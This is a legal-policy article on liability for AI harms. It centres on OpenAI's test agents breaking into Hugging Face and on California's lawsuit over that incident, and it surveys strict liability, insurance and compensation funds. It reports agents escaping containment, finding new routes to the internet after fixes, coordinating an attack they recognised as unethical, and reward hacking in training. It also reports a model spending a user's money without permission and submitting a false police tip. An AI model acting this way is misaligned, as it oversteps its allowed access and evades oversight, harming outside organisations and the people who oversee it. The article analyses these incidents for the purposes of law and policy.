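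Hacking laws cover these costs much more clearly. California's Penal Code section 502 expressly lets a victim recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered its systems. The main federal hacking law, the CFAA, counts such costs too. But the California law generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and the relevant parts of the federal law require intent. Hugging Face would therefore generally have to prove knowledge or intent to use the laws that most clearly cover its loss. Negligence requires neither, but it may not cover the loss.

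If a court allowed the negligence claim, the clean-up had cost $3 million, and the jury put 20 percent of the fault on Hugging Face for its own security weaknesses, Hugging Face would receive $2.4 million. Punitive damages could make the award much larger, but in California a company generally has to pay them only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct or approved it. The ignorance of OpenAI's leaders would therefore be a fairly good defense against punitive damages, though it is a weak defense to negligence.

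### A hacking prosecution

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same break-in. Chaudhry thought the United States would treat it as cyber-espionage and a likely crime under the CFAA, and would eventually bring charges or impose sanctions. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, as the foreign hackers would have.

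OpenAI wanted its agents to attack software that it had set up for them to attack, which is lawful. A prosecutor might still argue that OpenAI intended hacking and merely hit the wrong target, like a gunman who aims at one person and shoots another, but the comparison fails because the gunman's original aim was already a crime.

The prosecutor could also look for someone who discovered the break-in and let it continue. On June 27 staff knew that agents were moving around OpenAI's own network, but a company can authorize access to its own computers. By OpenAI's account, nobody realized its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Internal messages that contradicted this account would make the case much stronger.

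Recklessness would be easier to prove. When OpenAI restarted the tests, its staff had recently seen agents get into places where they did not belong. The company would reply that it had not ignored the danger, because it had spent two days fixing the flaws it knew about. A jury might reject that answer, but recklessness about the access itself is not enough for liability under the CFAA.

The forum post's proposal would change this result by attributing the agents' apparent intent to OpenAI. The evidence of that intent is unusually good, because METR found that agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. Mythos 5, by contrast, wrote that the maintainer it attacked was simulated.

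One critic in the thread doubted that the proposal would lead to many prosecutions. If a human employee had hacked Hugging Face, the critic argued, OpenAI would probably not face charges either, because Justice Department guidelines discourage prosecuting a company for one-off misconduct by ordinary staff. Someone replied that the employee could at least be prosecuted and would lose access to OpenAI's equipment. OpenAI has since shut down the research model and locked away its weights, which is similar to revoking an employee's access. It did so voluntarily, and no criminal court could have ordered it without first finding someone guilty.

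### *California v. OpenAI*

California could investigate without first finding a guilty mind or a large loss. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CyberScoop reported in August that 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama had issued its own subpoena.

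Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised the public strong safeguards while deliberately removing them in its experiments, and ignored signs that agents were escaping.

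*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the earlier incidents involved the Wikimedia Foundation and a public repository of software packages, among others. Agents allegedly also took data from Australian government websites, and some reached employee records at other organizations. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems.

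OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply is stronger against the claim that OpenAI's testing was unusually dangerous than against the claim that it misled people, because the second claim depends on what OpenAI itself told them.

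The press reports describe two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and none mentions a negligence claim. States can plead negligence against an AI company, as Florida did in its suit over ChatGPT. But it is unclear what loss of its own California could claim in a negligence suit over the break-in, since the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular person relied on its promises and lost money. The deception claim also fits the bug analogy, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its staff knew, without having to explain why the agents misbehaved.

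California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. Reaching $1 billion would take 400,000 violations, so the court would have to count something more numerous than incidents, such as the people who received a misleading statement.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe roads. It appeals to states mainly because a court can order the defendant to end a dangerous condition before it hurts more people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. Knowledge may matter here too. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses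 OpenAI of "knowingly" testing its models without the necessary safeguards.

Some courts have rejected such broad uses of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. California objects instead to experiments on OpenAI's own computers that affected outsiders, which is closer to the traditional nuisance of a factory whose fumes drift over a town.

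The 80 incidents would help California's nuisance case more than Hugging Face's negligence case. A judge in the negligence case might exclude many of them as irrelevant because each has its own victim and cause, but in the nuisance case they are evidence of a continuing danger. OpenAI can argue that the danger has passed, since it has shut down the research model and is restricting its research systems' internet access. It can also argue that a series of break-ins at particular organizations is not an injury to the public at large. California can respond that the next break-in could hit critical infrastructure.

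The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and OpenAI's profits from the practices the state calls risky. An injunction could directly control how OpenAI tests its models, which an award of clean-up costs would not. It would also require a judge to decide what counts as safe testing and to supervise it as the technology changes. The penalties would not go to Hugging Face. Bonta is also asking for restitution, but under the Unfair Competition Law this usually means returning money the defendant took from people, and OpenAI did not take any money from Hugging Face in the break-in.

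California's safety law for large developers, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED, because nobody died or was injured and the harm was not catastrophic. The state is relying instead on two much older and more general kinds of law. That supports the claim that existing law can apply to AI failures, although the state is not relying on negligence or intent.

### How much of it was a bug

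Several of the causes were ordinary faults in the systems around the models. The package service gave supposedly isolated agents an indirect route to the internet, and many tests shared one login for that service. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and nobody had set up an alarm based on the agents' reasoning. An engineer can inspect and correct each of these faults, and a jury can decide whether a reasonable company would have done so earlier.

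The agents' readiness to cheat seems to be at least partly a training fault. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating, and probing for weaknesses in the environment, increased during the training that produced the research model. This is good evidence that the rewards contributed, but the break-in might have happened without them. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with better rewards to find out.

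Nobody at OpenAI chose the message board, the target or the plan. A bug in a conventional program can spread to other machines, but it doesn't coordinate them to carry out a plan. METR describes one agent that assigned work to hundreds of others, and agents that gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group.

Even so, the agents' configuration had a large effect on what they did. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI gave its models the standard instructions and software that its commercial products use, and they compromised systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often. Hugging Face could call this an easy precaution. OpenAI would reply that the test was meant to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous, and that these instructions might have hidden it. That is a fair reason to omit the instructions, but it does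 not justify leaving the models a path to the internet.

The break-in differed most from a software bug in what happened after the repair. When an engineer fixes code that produces a wrong price, the program does not look for another way to get the price wrong. OpenAI closed the agents' known routes on July 5 and 6, and the agents found a new one the day after testing resumed. A company that restarts ordinary software after fixing the fault it found has usually been careful enough. But if agents have already escaped once, a court could reasonably expect the company to show that they would stay contained even if they found another flaw.

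## Losses that negligence leaves uncovered, and proposals to cover them

Negligence law, by design, leaves victims to bear losses that nobody's carelessness caused. Suppose OpenAI had kept its hacking tests switched off in July until it could show that the agents would stay contained even if they found another flaw, and the agents had escaped anyway. Hugging Face would have faced the same clean-up, but it could not have recovered the cost through a negligence claim because nobody had been careless. Negligence law also leaves victims with losses too small to sue over and losses too large for any company to pay.

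### Accidents that careful companies cause

In the earlier home agent example, the resident has no negligence claim if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the fire. A design-defect claim will usually fail for the same reason.

Self-driving cars could make such losses common. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that vehicle collisions kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States and that driver error causes most crashes. Today, a victim's family can usually point to a careless driver. Suppose automation cut the deaths to 4,000 a year. Many of the remaining deaths would not be due to anyone's carelessness, so the safer technology could leave a larger share of its victims without a claim.

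Some victims of a careless company recover nothing because they were slightly careless too. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as places where a plaintiff who is 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission, after he logged it into his grocery account. Under Virginia's rule, a negligence claim might have failed because logging the agent in could count as fault on his part.

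### Harms too small to sue over

Fowler would not have sued over $31 anyway. If an agent made the same mistake for a million users, they would lose $31 million in total and might still bring no lawsuits. Class actions let people combine small claims like these, but a company's terms of service can require each customer to go to arbitration alone, and the US Supreme Court generally enforces such terms.

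Other harms fall on the public in general. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI systems that spread misinformation or interfered in an election, though he doubts these risks are very large. State attorneys general can sometimes step in, as California's has against OpenAI.

Misconduct can also cause no loss that the law recognizes. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The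 tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

Few, if any, potential plaintiffs could win a lawsuit over the tip. The city lost a little staff time at most, and many courts don't let a government charge a wrongdoer for ordinary public services. The murder victim's family may have found the episode painful, but the law imposes only narrow duties to avoid causing emotional harm. A court could therefore decide that Anthropic was careless to let a model submit forms on live websites and still award no damages. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense while knowing that one has none, but nothing indicates that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent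 it.

That result is probably right for compensation. It is less satisfactory for deterrence, because the same oversight could have sent the model to a form where a false entry mattered more. Anderson describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations without a court order.

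### Losses larger than the company

A defendant who can't pay a damages award is judgment-proof, and the part of the award they can't pay doesn't deter them. People who deliberately misuse AI will often be in this position. Weil and colleagues give the example of terrorists who use a model to help build a biological or chemical weapon. The terrorists would owe their victims damages, but would probably have few assets a court could reach and would not care about being sued. Victims would therefore seek compensation from the developer, which has more money but not an unlimited amount.

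Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be well worth the money to society, but a developer that cared only about profit would not pay for it.

If a disaster would bankrupt a company, the company pays no more when the disaster is larger. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion loss, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of a $5 trillion loss. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

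How much this matters depends on how likely such catastrophes are. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that they account for most of the expected harm from AI, so a system built around compensation fails to address most of that harm. Someone who put the chance of the $10 trillion loss at 1 in 10 million would calculate an expected harm of only $1 million and would have little reason to redesign tort law to address it.

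### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

If somebody blasting rock hits a passer-by with rubble, they have to pay, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two conditions for this kind of strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

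Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove a breach, which would help people harmed by companies that took reasonable care. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and that the harm was a foreseeable result of what makes the activity dangerous. The rule covers only physical harm, so it would do little for people who lose only money. If a hacking agent got out despite every reasonable precaution, Hugging Face would still have to argue that altered data counts as damaged property.

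Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle to classify AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, because more developers will soon be able to build models with dangerous abilities, making it harder to call the activity uncommon. Weil's defenders could reply that very few companies train frontier models, even though many people use chatbots. Developers could then point to the Restatement, which treats supplying electricity as common because it reaches almost everyone, even though few companies do it.

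Courts have also been unwilling to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things. The Restatement comments that "it is not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous", but their improper use. That reasoning would protect a developer whose customer used its model to attack someone, but not a developer that ran hacking agents itself, as OpenAI did in July, because such a company is more like the person who sets off dynamite than the shop that sold it.

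A legislature could ignore these obstacles, but it would have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks how it would treat a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. Each poses less risk than the one before, and there is no obvious cutoff. Weil and colleagues would apply strict liability to only some AI harms and might ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

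Judges seem unlikely to make this change on their own. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a role in the parties' arguments. In those opinions, courts relied mainly on existing doctrines instead of creating new rules for AI.

### Tigers, cattle and dogs

The law on animals offers a more familiar route to strict liability. It is also easier to reconcile with the claim that machines have no minds, because nobody has to decide whether an animal meant to cause harm. Weil and Lior both use the tiger as a comparison because its owner pays for injuries even if the cage was good. In the LessWrong discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant preferred a comparison to farm animals. If cattle wander onto a neighbor's land and trample the crops, their owner traditionally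 pays for the damage, regardless of intent.

Another participant agreed about civil liability but objected to going further. They argued that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim. This limit is sensible, and it distinguishes the animal rule from the post's proposal to attribute an AI's intent to its deployer.

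The choice of animal matters. The old rule for pets, which Pearson adapts for AI users, would make a developer strictly liable once its own tests had revealed a dangerous tendency, giving it a reason not to run them. The tiger rule avoids this problem because it treats the animal as dangerous from the start. But that seems harsh for an email-writing model, which is more like a dog that has never bitten anyone.

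Animal law also limits strict liability to harm caused by the trait that makes the animal dangerous. If a tiger escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, its owner may not be strictly liable to a cyclist who runs into it. A court applying this rule to an AI agent would have to decide which dangers are characteristic of the agent, which would reopen the argument about how broadly to describe a foreseeable harm.

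In 1907 a Georgia court rejected a similar comparison for cars, refusing to class them with ferocious animals because people should instead fear the ferocity of the drivers. Lior told Douglas that AI is now where cars were in their early years, before seat belts and airbags, and that strict liability makes sense until better safety measures justify a shift to negligence. The 1907 case weakens her historical argument, since American courts mostly judged drivers by negligence even when cars were new and dangerous. Her point about timing still has some merit, because negligence works better once people know what a careful developer does.

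### What strict liability might cost

Strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful models, as Ramakrishnan fears. In a hypothetical example, a model for finding security flaws earns its developer $50 million a year after costs. Each year it also saves other people $200 million by preventing attacks, but criminals use it to do $80 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would stop. Society gains a net $170 million a year. A strictly liable developer would lose $30 million a year and withdraw the model, while a careful developer under negligence law would keep it available.

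Weil argues that liability slows development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want caution. That holds only for benefits the developer can charge for, which excludes the $200 million in this example. Weil has elsewhere proposed government subsidies for benefits the developer cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles particular requests. If a user asks what dose of a common medicine is safe, a developer that would be liable for any resulting self-harm has a reason to make its model refuse, even if the government subsidizes the company generously. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would help, and legislatures are unlikely to create one.

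This seems right for ordinary chatbots. It is less convincing for a system that could kill thousands of people, because the possible harm is much larger and the public has more reason to accept some lost benefits. Vaccines offer evidence for both sides. Ramakrishnan suggests that liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market. Congress responded in the 1980s by protecting manufacturers, but it also created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

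Strict liability might also invite weak claims. A participant in the forum thread imagined somebody building a deck by following bad advice from the free version of ChatGPT, breaking a leg when it collapsed, and winning the jury's sympathy against a trillion-dollar company. The participant compared this to suing McDonald's over hot coffee. Someone replied that the coffee in that case had been between 82 and 88 degrees Celsius and that the customer had suffered severe injuries, so it is a poor example of a frivolous suit. The deck suit is a better example, but it would be a problem only for a rule covering every harm from AI, because a rule limited to abnormally dangerous activities would not cover carpentry advice.

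The more serious worry is that companies would find ways around the rule. Another forum participant pointed out that someone who wanted to deploy a risky agent could set up a company with almost no assets to run it. A developer could also publish a model's weights to make misuse harder to trace. Both tactics work under negligence law too, but strict liability gives companies more reason to use them because those that stay solvent and identifiable would pay more.

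### Damages for near misses

Since no court can collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, Weil proposes that courts collect some of it earlier. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the company responsible would pay punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk it had taken.

In one example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the company deployed a system that would deceive people, and a system better at deception might have behaved well until it could do far more harm.

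The size of the punitive damages depends on the expected number of near misses per catastrophe. In the earlier calculation, the developer could not pay $9 trillion of the $10 trillion loss. Dividing that $9 trillion by the number of near misses gives the punitive damages needed for each one.

| Near misses expected per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each | Could a $1 trillion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
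| 1,000 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 100 | $90 billion | Yes |
| 10 | $900 billion | Barely, and only once |
| 5 | $1.8 trillion | No |

With 100 near misses per catastrophe and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe, the developer should expect 0.1 near misses. Its expected punitive damages are therefore $9 billion. It could also expect to lose $1 billion in the catastrophe itself, so its total expected loss is $10 billion, equal to the expected harm. The developer would then have a reason to buy the $3 billion safety measure.

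Weil acknowledges that the method fails if near misses are rare, and says society might then need a regulator to approve models before release. A company might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a comment under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem and wants the damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also tend to prevent the larger one. A developer that trained its agents not to lie to trial participants would then gain little if the agents would still lie about more important things.

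Basing damages for a near miss on the risk of catastrophe is reasonable in principle, but a court would need to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, and nobody does. Damages for the same event could be $9 billion or $900 billion, depending on which expert the jury believed.

Current law also restricts punitive damages, which usually require malice or recklessness that a careful company lacks. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the trial participants had suffered $20 million of harm, that guideline would suggest a limit of about $180 million, or 0.2% of $90 billion. The Court has let judges consider harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but never harm close to this scale.

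The proposal would also not cover the Philadelphia tip. A court generally can't award punitive damages to someone who has no valid claim, so a developer would pay nothing if its model misbehaved but happened to hurt nobody. A regulator with the power to fine companies for dangerous incidents could act even when nobody was hurt.

### Insurance

Many businesses already have some insurance for AI through policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. A doctor's malpractice policy may pay when the doctor relies on a faulty AI diagnosis, and a software company's professional or cyber policy may cover errors by its chatbot. Douglas cites a report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risks is silent. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked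 to AI.

Some insurers are reducing this exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors' decisions. Other insurers see a new market in covering AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors through a company called Armilla.

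Lior told Douglas that she doesn't expect exclusions to spread as they did in the early years of cyber insurance, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Once most businesses use AI, a policy that excludes it entirely would cover little. She expects insurers to rewrite their policies after a major loss. Until then, someone who wins a lawsuit against a small clinic may find that the clinic's policy excludes AI and that the clinic can't pay.

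Compulsory insurance would address this, as it does for drivers. Weil and colleagues propose requiring it for certain uses of AI, and a Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a version in which the required amount rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Compulsory insurance would also stop people from running risky agents through companies with no assets, since a company would need a policy before it could start.

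Insurers could then charge lower premiums for safer agents, as car insurers already do for safer drivers. If an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If isolating the agent from the internet halves that chance, the insurer can cut the annual premium by about $5 million, which gives the developer a reason to isolate it if doing so costs less than that.

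But car insurers have records of millions of crashes, and nobody has comparable data on rogue agents. AI losses may also occur together, unlike house fires in different states. Weil and colleagues point out that a flaw in one popular model could cause failures in many products at once. An insurer that had sold policies to all of those products' makers would face the claims simultaneously.

Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit, though a higher one than the developer's assets. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $5 billion or $5 trillion of damage. Punitive damages for near misses would be hard to insure because California and some other states don't allow insurance against punitive damages.

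Another model for handling the largest losses is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to recover damages but caps the industry's liability. Preventing nuclear accidents depends mainly on strict regulation. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. He also argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows what rules would make a frontier model safe.

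### Funds that pay without a lawsuit

A no-fault scheme is different from strict liability, as a participant in the thread pointed out, although people often use "no-fault liability" to mean strict liability, including in the title of the LessWrong post. Strict liability still requires the victim to sue a particular company and prove that it caused the harm. Under a no-fault scheme, the victim applies to a fund, which pays if it covers that kind of injury. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation covers almost every kind of accidental injury this way, and in exchange people there generally can't sue for compensation.

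American examples are narrower. According to Haykel, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid out more than $4 billion in industry money since the 1980s. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. This compensates people quickly without removing the threat of liability.

A fund for AI could pay the family of somebody killed by a carefully designed self-driving car. It could also pay small claims like Fowler's, if applying were easy enough to be worthwhile. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for a narrow problem, such as unauthorized transactions by financial agents, and requiring companies to report incidents so that the fund has data for setting its charges.

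The main objection to a common fund is that companies may take less care if it pays for their accidents. The fund could charge riskier companies more, but it would need the same data that insurers lack. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid subsidizing the others, which would leave the fund covering the riskiest ones. Copying the oil spill fund would preserve more of the incentive to take care, but somebody would still have to establish who was liable.

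Deciding who qualifies would also be hard. If a self-driving car and a careful human driver each injure a pedestrian, a fund for AI harms would compensate only the pedestrian hit by the self-driving car. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government compensation scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI. New Zealand avoids the problem by covering accidents in general, but adopting such a scheme in the United States would be an enormous change to make because of one technology.

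### Bills that would limit liability

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish details of their training data and of their products' limitations and known failure modes. They would lose the protection if they behaved recklessly or fraudulently.

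Haykel writes that the RISE Act would make the professional legally responsible for the AI's errors. But a doctor isn't liable for an AI's mistake that no reasonable doctor could have noticed, and under the Act the developer wouldn't be liable either, even if it had tested the product carelessly. The patient would get nothing, although they might have won a lawsuit under present law.

California's SB 813, as it stood in May 2025, would have let private organizations certify developers whose safety measures passed an audit. Certified developers would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Haykel worries that the certifiers would depend on developers for business and might compete by being lenient. An audit could also become outdated within months as models improved.

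An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier AI developers from liability for catastrophic harms, such as mass deaths or at least $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Liability is already a weak deterrent for the largest of these losses because no company could pay for them, and the bill would remove much of the remaining deterrent. SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, the AI safety law that Illinois enacted in July 2026.

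Narrower protection for certified developers would be easier to justify. Haykel suggests capping the damages they owe, or protecting them only from lawsuits by customers who chose to use their product. The second option would still allow lawsuits by bystanders, who had no chance to read a warning or negotiate a contract.

Congress is also considering the AI LEAD Act, which would expand liability by creating a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability principles. It and the RISE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.
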